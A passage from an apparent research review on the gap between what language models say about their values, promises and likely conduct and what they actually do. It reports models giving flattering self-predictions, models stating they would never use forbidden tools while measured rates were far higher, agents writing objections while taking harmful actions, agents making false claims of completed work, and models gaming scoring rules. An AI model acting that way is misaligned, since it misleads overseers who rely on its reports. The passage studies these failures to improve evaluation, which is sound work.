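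Bo and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two tasks make them hard to compare directly. The models gave their ratings without seeing any track record, so a model could trust experts in general and still sensibly bet on an algorithm that had performed well. The bets are better evidence of bias. Most models were more likely to spot the better source when it was the algorithm, and this tendency disappeared when both sources were labeled as algorithms, so the human label itself must have affected the choice.

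Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and models from the Claude 4.5 family. The newer models rated humans and algorithms about equally and identified the better source more accurately. The stated–revealed gap had slightly reversed, with the ratings now favoring algorithms more than the bets did. Because the gap changed direction within 18 months, it is a poor basis for general claims about language models.

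### Inferring costs from medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' decisions with their own accounts of what drives them. The researchers gave four models patient cases from four areas, such as heart disease and infant fever. For each case, a model diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In response to a separate prompt, it estimated the probability p that the patient had the illness.

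The researchers then looked for the costs that would best explain the decisions. A wrong diagnosis costs c₁, a missed illness costs c₂ and deferring costs c₃. If p is the model's estimate of the probability of illness, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c₁ for diagnosing, p × c₂ for ruling out and c₃ for deferring. With costs of 1, 4 and 0.5, the expected costs at an estimate of 30% are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so the model should defer. At 60% it should diagnose, because the expected cost of diagnosing falls to 0.4. Models don't always choose the option with the lowest expected cost, so Yamin and colleagues assumed only that lower-cost options are more likely, and chose the costs under which the observed decisions were most probable. This method can estimate only the ratios between the costs.

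Each model was also asked which cost ratios it would use, both for the medical area in general and for particular cases. The table gives the share of actual decisions that match the lowest-cost option under each set of costs.

| Model | Fitted costs | Reported costs, general | Reported costs, per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
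| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions better in every row, but they have an advantage because the researchers scored them on the same decisions used to fit them. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, so fitting a low cost to deferring matches nearly every decision but gives little evidence of how the model weighs errors. For Llama 4 Scout, the fitted costs did barely better than the costs it reported for particular cases. For the other models, asking about a particular case did not reliably improve on asking the general question, and DeepSeek-R1's reports got worse.

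Adding a model's own probability estimate to the decision prompt raised the match with fitted costs from 74.6% to 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and it made the models defer less. The estimate changed how the model decided without giving it new evidence about the patient, which is another reason to ask for such estimates in a scratch copy.

### Where a gap can come from

A mismatch in these studies could mean that a model endorses one value and acts on another. It could also come from a change in the situation or the form of the answer, since each design changes at least one of these.

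| Study | Change in the situation | Change in the form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | General question to specific scenario | None intended |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Pair of values to detailed dilemma | Neutral options in one half only, in one version |
| Shen and colleagues | Value in a setting to a specific act | Agreement scale to choice of two |
| Rakshit and colleagues | None | Ratings to free text |
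| Bo and colleagues | No track record to ten past results | Rating to bet |
| Yamin and colleagues | None for per-case reports | Numerical costs to choice of three |

The form of the answer can greatly affect the correlation. For Llama 3.1 405B, adding two options to the stated half moved it by about 0.5, even though the values and dilemmas stayed the same.

Every revealed choice in the table is also a written reply to a prompt. No tool runs, and no model faces the result of its choice (even the $100 bet pays the model nothing), so Wang and colleagues' objection to hypothetical choices applies to all six designs. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice between two actions may oversimplify real decisions. These studies also don't test whether a model can predict what it will do in a scenario it is about to face, which is a separate test of self-knowledge.

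Some evidence suggests that choices in detailed scenarios predict behavior. Chiu and colleagues report that the values models reveal in the study's dilemmas predict risky behavior in the same dataset and in HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests. The HarmBench result matters more, because a link within one set of dilemmas could reflect how the researchers built it. A defender of these designs could cite these results as support for the view that scenario choices predict behavior better than answers about general values, but showing that would require putting both to the same test. A general tendency toward risky behavior is also much broader than what an agent will do at one frozen state.

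Yamin and colleagues compare stated costs with costs fitted to the models' decisions. The fitted costs explain the decisions clearly better for three of the four models, though the same decisions were used for fitting. They also tested whether fitted costs predict the effect of a new prompt. When they told the models which costs to use, the predicted improvement in decisions correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. When they supplied the true probability of illness instead, the correlation was −0.26, because this changed the costs implied by the models' decisions as well as the information they had. Choices in one scenario are therefore a reasonable guide to choices in similar ones, but even one added line in the prompt can make them a poor guide, and a continuation differs from a written scenario by much more than one line.

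## Models' predictions and promises about their own conduct

When an evaluator asks an agent what it would do, the answer may contain information about that particular agent, or it may reflect only what the model has learned about AI assistants in general. In the second case, another model could have answered just as well. Researchers distinguish the two by comparing a model's predictions about itself with predictions from sources that have no special access to it.

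### The claim that models can introspect

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behavior. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, the first model predicted itself better than the second did, so they argued that it had access to something the records did not contain. The first model also kept predicting itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behavior. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones and on tasks unlike those in the training.

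*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections. First, Binder and colleagues' models needed extra training before they showed strong signs of introspection, so ordinary models may lack the ability. Second, models differ in their training data and built-in tendencies, and these differences alone may let a model predict itself better than another model can. For example, a model with a bias toward the first option in a list might pick that option and predict that it will, without any insight into itself.

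An evaluator who only wants to forecast one agent's next action doesn't need to know whether the agent's answers match its behavior because of introspection or a shared bias, since both kinds of match are equally useful. The source of the match matters more when the evaluator compares agents. If the answers reflect general knowledge about AI assistants, an agent with better answers may just know more about assistants and behave no differently from the others.

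### A prediction test with controls

Blandfort and Pawar tested self-knowledge on a much larger scale and mostly without special training. They tested six small and mid-sized models, and they tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for twelve model entries in total. Their nine evaluations measure demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, giving in to a user's objections, gaming a scoring rule, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools under pressure, harmful actions in workplace scenarios, and two behaviors of an airline's customer-service agent (breaking company policy and handing the customer over to a human).

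Each evaluation measures the model's rate in many conditions. In the test of giving in, a model answers an exam question correctly, and a user then insists on a different answer. The rate is how often the model abandons its correct answer, and each exam subject is a condition. For a plain self-report, the researchers described the situation and asked the model in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

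They scored predictions with the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and 0 when they are unrelated. A model can score well if it correctly predicts which subjects it gives in on more often, even if all its estimates are too low. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero.

Measured rates come from a limited number of trials, such as 20 questions per exam subject, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation that noise allows, the *noise ceiling*, by simulating the measurement twice from the observed rates and correlating the two results. They averaged this correlation over 300 pairs and took its square root. If the average is 0.81, for example, the ceiling is 0.9, and a prediction's correlation of 0.45 is half the ceiling.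 They dropped cases where the average was below 0.5 because the measured rates were too noisy to test predictions against.

They compared fifteen prediction methods, which differ in what information is used and whose behavior is asked about. The table lists the main ones.

| Prediction method | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Model's own rate, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
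| Rate of AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Which of two situations makes the behavior likelier | 0.22 |
| Model's own rate, given its results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same results, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
| Model's own rate, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Rate of AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves on those items, averaged | 0.35 |
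| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact items improved self-prediction from 0.04 to 0.24, but the median result was still only 27% of the noise ceiling, so measurement noise can't explain the weak scores. The answers were also stable across repeated questions, so random variation can't explain the scores either.

The improvement from seeing the items was not specific to the model. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking about "you", and the difference was not distinguishable from zero. The averaged answers of other models worked better than the model's own, though the comparison somewhat favors them because averaging reduces noise. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with the behavior of one model at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with that of other models.

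Models predicted their own behavior from their records no better than other models did. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a model's behavior better than the model itself did from the same results, but it might just be better at reading such records. To check this, the researchers had six models read one another's records. The models averaged 0.24 when predicting their own behavior and 0.25 when predicting the others' behavior.

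The average behavior of other models gave the best predictions, but an evaluator can use it only after measuring those models under the same conditions. Its accuracy also depends on how similarly models behave. It correlated at 0.89 with how often a model gamed the scoring rule and at 0.83 with accuracy on exam questions, so self-knowledge could add little. For policy violations by the airline agent, the correlation was −0.09. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the behavior is specific to a model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with other models' average behavior and c is the noise ceiling. This gives about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.97 for the agent's policy violations. Self-knowledge could have helped most with the agent, but self-predictions made with the test items reached a correlation of only 0.11. Each model's score on that evaluation is based on only seven tasks.

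Newer models' self-reports were not clearly better. On four evaluations that allowed all the models to be compared, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. This doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

### Flattering answers

Naming the model changed its predictions but didn't make them more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, the models predicted higher rates for themselves than for others. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned. The bias was also much larger on some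 evaluations than others. Every model answered that it would never use forbidden tools, and these predictions were on average 42 points below the measured rates.

A test of wording suggests why. When the researchers asked about "you", 72% of answers were exactly zero, compared with 49% when they asked the same question about AI agents in general. A model asked what it would do often states a policy, such as "I would not", but when asked about other agents, it estimates a frequency. Describing the behavior more precisely could make the answers less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted from a general description that it would game the scoring rule 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to zero when the question explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

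The same tendency could affect a probe such as "Would you abandon this line of research?" if one answer sounds more responsible. It should matter less when neither option would reflect badly on the model, as in many choices between two hypotheses. Blandfort and Pawar found that naming the model had no effect on predictions of demographic bias, where neither direction of the score was flattering.

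Paired comparisons partly avoid this problem. The researchers showed a model two situations and asked in which it would be more likely to behave in a given way, a question it can answer without stating any particular rate. This raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.22, and from 0 to 0.21 for forbidden tools. But when the models saw the exact items, paired comparisons had no advantage (0.22 against 0.24).

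This gives only limited support to forced-choice probes, because the options were two situations, not two actions in the same situation. An evaluator could use the method more directly by showing an agent two frozen states and asking in which one it would be more likely to give up. That might reveal which states make giving up more likely, but not whether the agent will give up in either.

### Training models on their own behavior

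In one experiment, Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by training each on its measured tendency to say yes regardless of the question. The models became much better at predicting this tendency in question categories they had not trained on. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

But the training also changed the behavior. The tendency, measured as the difference between two rates, shifted by 0.27 in Llama and by 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. An evaluator who trains an agent to predict itself therefore has to measure its behavior again after the training, because the training data describe an earlier version. The gains in prediction also did not carry over widely to the nine evaluations. Predictions of demographic bias improved, but partly because the training made the models behave more like one another.

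A second experiment followed Binder and colleagues more closely. The researchers trained models on 30,000 examples to predict one property of their own next reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the average correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior on the main evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting a reply to one prompt is thus a different ability from accurately describing how one tends to behave across many situations.

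As a possible explanation, Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that while a model processes a prompt, its internal activations already contain information about the reply it is about to give, and training can teach it to report that information. In their account, a tendency across many situations is not present in the processing of any single prompt, so training can only teach it to the model as a fact about itself. They did not examine the models' activations, so this remains untested.

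### Probing in the middle of a run

Their explanation gives a reason to expect a probe at a frozen state to be more accurate than a general self-report. The probe concerns one specific context and, at least for simple choices, one next action. Blandfort and Pawar caution that, on the agent tasks, the model saw only the opening state when it made its prediction. The airline agent could take up to 40 steps while a simulated customer kept pressing it. A model predicting the outcome from the start has to guess what the customer will say, what the tools will return and how it will respond to each. After the customer has objected three times, those events are in the context, and the model only has to predict its response to the third objection.

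The scores are consistent with this difficulty. With the test items in view, self-prediction scored 0.43 for exam accuracy and 0.37 for giving in to objections, where the model could see everything that defined the test. It scored 0.11 for the airline agent's policy violations and 0.06 for use of forbidden tools. No condition tested the same agents from the middle of a run, so the expected improvement has not been tested.

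Models' self-predictions are also open to doubt because most agents have not been specifically trained to make them. Without that training, models varied widely in how well they predicted even their next reply. Llama was right 45.8% of the time, barely better than the 43.2% it would have reached by always giving the most common answer. Qwen3-30B did worse than that baseline, while Gemma and DeepSeek V4 Flash did clearly better.

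More context doesn't necessarily remove the flattering bias either. In the workplace scenarios, the models saw all the material, including the emails, and still predicted that they would almost never take the harmful action. Their predictions were 33 points too low on average.

When an agent accurately predicts mid-run what it will do, another model might be able to predict it equally well. An evaluator can check this by giving a different model the same frozen state and asking what the agent will do. If that model's answers match the agent's continuations as often as the agent's own answers do, asking the agent itself does not improve the forecast.

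Watching an agent in a similar situation is a poor substitute for letting it continue from the exact frozen state. Blandfort and Pawar observed models in newly generated scenarios that resembled the real tests, and the resulting rates correlated with behavior in the real tests at only 0.14, compared with 0.24 for asking a model about the real items.

### Promises before the choice

Unlike a probe answer given in a scratch copy, a promise stays in the conversation, where it might make the agent more likely to keep its word. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* collected promises and choices in the same conversation. The researchers asked an agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a multiple-choice case from a regulated field, and then pushed back on its decision. Across 5,760 runs with three open-weight models, every agent professed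 strong compliance.

When the agents had their usual persona and notes on past decisions, about 94% to 97% of these promises matched the final choice. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would still be zero, because an agent that always promises to comply matches its own behavior only as often as it complies. When the researchers removed the persona and notes, Gemma's violation rate rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, but the model still promised strong compliance every time.

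The first question was general, and the researchers acknowledge that a question about the specific scenario might have distinguished the agents better. Every run included a promise, so the experiment can't show whether promising made the agents more compliant. The study also cites an analysis by Zhao and colleagues of 345,000 agent runs from 80 models, which found that the traits models reported correlated only weakly with the traits their behavior showed.

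### Objecting while acting

An agent can also contradict itself within a single run. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models ordinary office tools and clearly unethical workplace requests in five languages. In 16,822 cases, a model called a tool that could change something and supplied meaningful arguments. An automated judge classified 8.57% of these cases, or about 0.7% of all trials, as combining a harmful action with a refusal or ethical objection in the text.

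The exact share is uncertain. When one of the researchers labeled 83 Portuguese cases by hand, only two-thirds of those the judge had placed in this category belonged there, though the judge also missed some. Adjusting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a confidence interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. Models also differed widely, and two Llama models accounted for about half of the cases.

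Bonás and colleagues replayed the tool calls in a simulated company, and 69% of those that came with a refusal or objection changed the company's files or records. The judge read the model's final text, which the model could have written after acting, so an objection was not necessarily a false prediction. Still, an evaluator who scores only the text would count some harmful runs as refusals.

### Promises the agent cannot keep

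Some promises fail because the agent is wrong about what its software allows. If a user asks for a reminder the next morning, an agent without a scheduling tool can't send it, because the agent runs only when the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 293 requests of this kind to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about their limits, 37.2% of responses contained an impossible promise, and another 8.7% contained a false claim that the model had already done something.

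The automated checker flagged too many replies, but the combined rate was at least 31.5% even with every disputed case counted as harmless. The much larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses, though it was also the judge.

Telling the small models that they could not act between messages lowered their failure rate by about 21 percentage points when they had no tools. The same kind of information made no difference when they had a scheduler. In the scheduler setting, 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call came without one, even after the researchers excluded replies that mainly asked the user for details.

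A probe can elicit a choice that the harness doesn't let the agent carry out. For example, a research agent might answer that it would check a training run again in an hour, although nothing in its harness will restart the agent. The continuation will then differ from the answer even if the agent reported its intention accurately. Before counting such a difference as a stated–revealed gap, an evaluator can check whether the harness permits the stated choice. If the evaluator describes the harness in the probe, the continuation needs the same description, or the two will start from different states.

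## Reading a situation correctly and still acting wrongly

When an agent acts badly, it may have misread the situation, or it may have read it correctly and chosen badly. Researchers can tell the two apart only at decision points where they know both the facts and the right action. They can then ask a model about each separately and see which answer is wrong.

### The knowing–doing gap

Researchers call a failure to act on correct knowledge the *knowing–doing gap*. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as occurring when a model can write out a correct solution, even the right algorithm, but can't execute it. The survey credits the observation to a 2025 paper by Davide Paglieri and colleagues.

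*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured the gap with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options whose average rewards it has to discover. A standard rule scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for options the agent has rarely tried, and the agent should pick the option with the highest score. The researchers had a model calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations gave the right option 89% of the time, but it tended to choose greedily, taking the best of the options it had already tried.

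Smaller models also often get the calculation wrong. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three options, in which Qwen2.5-7B worked out the right option in only 13.7% of steps. When it did, it chose that option 41.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected by chance. For PaperGuide-7B, a model built to read papers as an agent, the rate was 50.3%.

When a model calculates and chooses in the same reply, it has its own correct answer in its context when it acts. When an evaluator questions a scratch copy of an agent, the original agent lacks even that help, because the copy's answer never enters its context.

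### Asking about the facts and the action separately

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind, with 19,663 frozen states. Most came from three text-based simulators, such as a household where the agent has to find, clean and put away objects, and others came from customer service and coding. At each state, the researchers asked the model which of the listed actions to take next. They also asked it factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded, what the agent was holding, or whether a policy permitted an action. The model saw only the state when answering each question, not its other answers. In the simulators, an action counted as right if it was the first step of a shortest plan based on what the agent had seen so far, or if it explored somewhere new when the agent hadn't yet seen what it needed.

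The researchers tested seventeen fast systems, which pick from a list of options without writing any reasoning. Fourteen were *System One models*, products and open models built for such choices. The other three were ordinary language models, from which the researchers read off the probability of each option. GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers, served as a reference. The table shows the percentage of states with each combination of answers for five of the systems.

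| System | All facts right, action right | All facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Eikos-27B | 69.1 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| JEV | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Kev-9B | 41.6 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 |

For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came at states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. This share is high partly because these systems rarely misread anything. GPT-6.1 Sol got every fact right at 94% of states, so about 94% of its wrong actions would have come at those states if misreading had no effect on its choices, compared with the actual 85%. It chose wrongly at about 10% of the states where it had all the facts right and at 30% of the others, so misreading made errors more likely.

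Getting the facts right does not reliably lead to the right action. The six systems chose the wrong action in 10% to 21% of the states where they got every fact right, and the right action in 62% to 70% of the states where they got at least one fact wrong. On 600 states from a cooking game, Gemma and the commercial model JEV both answered every factual question correctly, but JEV chose the right action in 95.0% of the states and Gemma in 73.2%. In another test, the researchers edited one field in a customer's record so that the policy required a different tool call. Four strong systems answered every question about the edited record correctly, but changed their call in only 22% to 57% of cases.

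Li and colleagues used the simulators to replay the choices marked wrong and found that 5% to 42% of them, depending on the system and the simulator, were as good as the listed choices. In the cooking game, this was true of 96% of the wrong actions that GPT-6.1 Sol chose after getting all the facts right. In customer service, GPT-6.1 Sol often replied to the user when the expected action was a tool call, typically to make a change the user had just confirmed. These replies counted as errors because the labels came from successful runs that had made the call. The 85% figure for GPT-6.1 Sol therefore includes many choices that were harmless or arguably sensible.

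### When the facts determine the action

If an agent answers factual questions correctly and then chooses wrongly, that is evidence of poor decision-making only if the questions covered everything the choice depends on. Suppose an evaluator asks the agent with the broken search tool whether its last result was relevant and how many actions it has left. In one state, the agent has misspelled a name in all five queries and should search again with the right spelling. In another, the spelling was correct, and the agent should give up on the tool and answer. The correct replies are the same in both states (not relevant, three actions left), so an agent could get both questions right and still have no basis for choosing. Asking whether the name was spelled correctly would distinguish the two states.

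Li and colleagues turn this into a test that needs no model. They group all the states that have the same correct factual answers and check whether at least one action is right in every state of the group. Comparing states two at a time is not enough. Suppose the right actions are "search or look up" in one state, "look up or answer" in another and "search or answer" in a third. Any two of these states share a right action, but no action is right in all three.

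In recorded runs, an evaluator can't list every possible state, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the questions are sufficient. The researchers therefore generated 1,200 states in which the questions were certain to be sufficient. Each state contained a household or refund procedure with four ordered rules. The model had to apply the first rule whose condition held, or take a default action if none did. The history established the four facts the rules depended on, plus four irrelevant facts that each made some other action tempting.

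JEV answered the questions about the rule facts almost perfectly, and it always chose the right action when it saw only a list of the facts. When it had to choose from the history, it was right 79.1% of the time. In about half of its 251 errors, it applied a later rule and skipped an earlier one that also held, and in most of the others it acted on one of the irrelevant facts. Adding the correct rule facts to the history raised its accuracy to 97.4%, while adding the irrelevant facts lowered it to 75.1%.

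The researchers then gave each system the factual answers it had produced in separate requests. They also wrote code that applied the rules to those answers and picked the action without calling the model. The table shows how often the chosen action was right.

| Model | Model chooses from the history | Model also sees its own answers | Code applies the rules to the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79% | 97% | 99.6% |
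| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% | 96% | 98.7% |
| Clef-27B | 59% | 75% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 77% | 96.5% |

The code succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, so the models' answers contained what the decision required, but the models failed to combine it. This remedy works only where someone can write down the rules, which is rarely possible for choices such as which hypothesis to investigate. The failure is not universal, since Gemma chose correctly from the history 99.1% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 92.8% of the time, but 60 of its 86 errors involved a misread fact, so giving it its own answers hardly helped.

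### Naming the next step without taking it

The generated states had explicit rules, but most agents have to plan. On 644 states from the household simulator, Li and colleagues also asked for the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance. JEV named the right one 66.8% of the time. In 37% of its 183 wrong choices of action, it had answered all the factual questions and the sub-goal question correctly but then picked an action that did not fit. This is close to a stated–revealed gap, because the model's action contradicts the sub-goal it named.

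GPT-6.1 Sol showed the opposite mismatch. Its sub-goal answers matched the researchers' labels in only 35.2% of states, but it chose a right action in 95%. It may have planned its route in steps that the labels did not capture. Scoring it on the sub-goal question would have greatly underestimated its judgment.

In a sample of 2,783 of the original states, listing the factual questions before the action question, without answers, raised most systems' accuracy on the action question by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Supplying a system's own answers corrected about a third of the errors JEV made despite having all the facts right, but it also turned a small share of the correct choices, which were much more numerous, into errors.

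None of these states came from an agent running as it would in use. In the simulators, scripted players created the histories, sometimes with random or invalid moves mixed in, so a model may have faced situations that it would never have got itself into. No run continued after the question either. The "action" was a forced choice from a list, so the experiment shows a model's answers about facts disagreeing with its answers about actions. This is fairly close to real use for a System One model, because software would carry out whichever option it picked. The question is much more like a quiz than a run for GPT-6.1 Sol, which could otherwise reason across many steps and call tools.

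### Beliefs in the activations

A model's activations may also contain information that the model reports badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares three open-weight models' statements about a game with information decoded from their activations. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and their payoffs depend on both choices. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability that is not given to the model. The researchers trained a linear readout to estimate this probability from the model's activations just before it chose. They also prompted the model separately, with the same history, for its own estimate.

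The researchers ran similar tests with other hidden information, including opponents' cards in a simplified poker game. The readout was more accurate than the stated answer in four of five tests. The exception was guessing a secret word in a party game, where they used a cruder, untrained readout. So a wrong answer to a factual question doesn't prove that the information was missing.

The researchers then calculated the *best response* to each belief, which is the action with the highest expected payoff if the belief is true. Suppose A gives the model 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if it plays B, while B gives 3 and 8. If the model believes that the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A's expected payoff is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points and B's is 4.5, so the model should play A. If it believes 60%, A's expected payoff is 4.4 and B's is 5, so it should play B.

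In about 95% of these two-action games, the best response to the model's decoded belief about its opponent would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random play, while the best response to its decoded belief would have achieved about 97%. The same pattern held for the beliefs the models stated, which are more relevant to questioning an agent. A model's answer about its opponent often implied a better action than the one it preferred.

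The 95% figure compares the best response with the probabilities the model gave to A and B, so a model that favored the better action 90% of the time would still count as having lost something. The researchers also drew the payoffs independently at random, so in about half the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that picks the worse action in those games has failed to compare the payoffs, regardless of its belief about the opponent. The opponent's probability of playing A is roughly the share of A's in its past moves, and a simple predictor that Sobotka and colleagues trained on the game information in the prompt estimated it nearly as well as the readout did. The result is therefore good evidence that the models played worse than their information allowed, but weaker evidence that they ignored a belief they had already formed.

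Part of the loss came from how the answers were labeled. The models often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled "A", but a much lower one when it was labeled "B". They favored "A" even when the researchers changed the order of the options. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' actions considerably, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs. Newer models may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

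*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar split in text-based grid worlds. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a readout of Qwen2.5-7B's activations ranked a hazardous medical case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. These percentages measure different things, so the 53-point difference that the paper reports does not measure how much knowledge the model failed to use. A model could rank cases almost perfectly and still miss half the hazards because it flags too few cases.

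### What a failure to act costs

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures the cost of agents' decisions, which distinguishes harmless mistakes from disastrous ones in a way that counting wrong actions does not. In its simulation, an agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, change over time, and the agent sees only noisy signs of them, such as longer waits at the port. Each week the agent must write down its reasoning and place an order. Sea freight costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20.

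To separate poor inference from poor action, the researchers compared the agent with a reference policy that receives the same weekly observations. This policy uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action with the lowest average cost. A policy that could see the hidden conditions would be an unfair comparison, because the agent's shortfall would then include things it had no way of knowing. The low end of the scale is a simple rule that ignores all the signs and orders enough each week to bring stock back to a fixed level.

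An agent's *skill score* is the amount it saved compared with the simple rule, divided by the amount the reference policy saved. In one simulation, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's score was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26, so it saved about a quarter of what good use of the signs would have saved. A negative score means the agent did worse than the simple rule, which ignored the signs.

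Four models ran the same 50 simulations once each. In its written reasoning, each model named 84% to 88% of the serious problems, usually in the week the problem began. Their average skill scores varied much more, at 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In simulations with long port congestion and rising demand, the models ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem.

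Deb and Krishnan caution that those shortages don't directly measure inaction. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had named a problem than in weeks when it had missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The two models with negative scores had among the lowest shortage rates, and their runs suggest that they overspent on protection. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units when weekly demand was about 20 and 117 units were already on the way.

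The researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to how the models act rather than what they infer, but their evidence is incomplete. The reference policy uses the true probabilities that a problem will start, persist or end, while the models received only a general description. A model can therefore name port congestion correctly and still misjudge how long it will last. The detection rate also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that reports problems too readily could score well on detection and then overspend.

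Agents in this experiment, unlike those in the tests with frozen states, face the results of their own earlier choices, but the experiment does not compare what they say they would do with what they did. In the simulation where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.26, it correctly identified congestion at the port but counted the 104 units in transit as adequate supply, even though many were stuck behind that congestion. It wrote that ordering more would only add to an oversized pipeline, and ordered nothing while its shelves were empty. If an evaluator had frozen the run at that point and asked what it would do, its answer would probably have matched its action.

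## How a forced answer changes as the agent reasons

Many agents write out long reasoning before each action, but when an evaluator asks for a one-word answer, they often give it without reasoning. A mismatch between the answer and the action could therefore come from the missing reasoning rather than from the difference between stating and acting. Researchers can test this by stopping a model at different points in its reasoning and making it answer each time.

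### Forcing an answer partway through

A model's *reasoning trace* is the text it writes before it answers or acts. To get a *forced answer* from the middle of a trace, researchers cut the trace at that point, add the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, and append the start of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", for the model to complete. When the options are single words or letters, as in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers can compute the probability of each option from a single output. The model gives every possible next token a score before it picks one, and the softmax formula turns the options' scores z into probabilities, p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b), where the sum covers all the options. If up, down, left and right score 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. *Thought Anchors* (2025) instead forced 100 answers at each sentence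 and counted how often each answer occurred, which also works for longer answers.

The original trace never contains the forced answer, which shows what the model would say if it had to stop at the cut. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this from how the model would do if it kept reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the words added to force an answer push the model to commit when it might have continued to deliberate.

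### From a quick answer to a settled one

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* applied this method to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning and moved one cell up, down, left or right. The researchers forced an answer at up to 80 points in each trace, for a total of 98,310 forced answers over 1,276 decisions.

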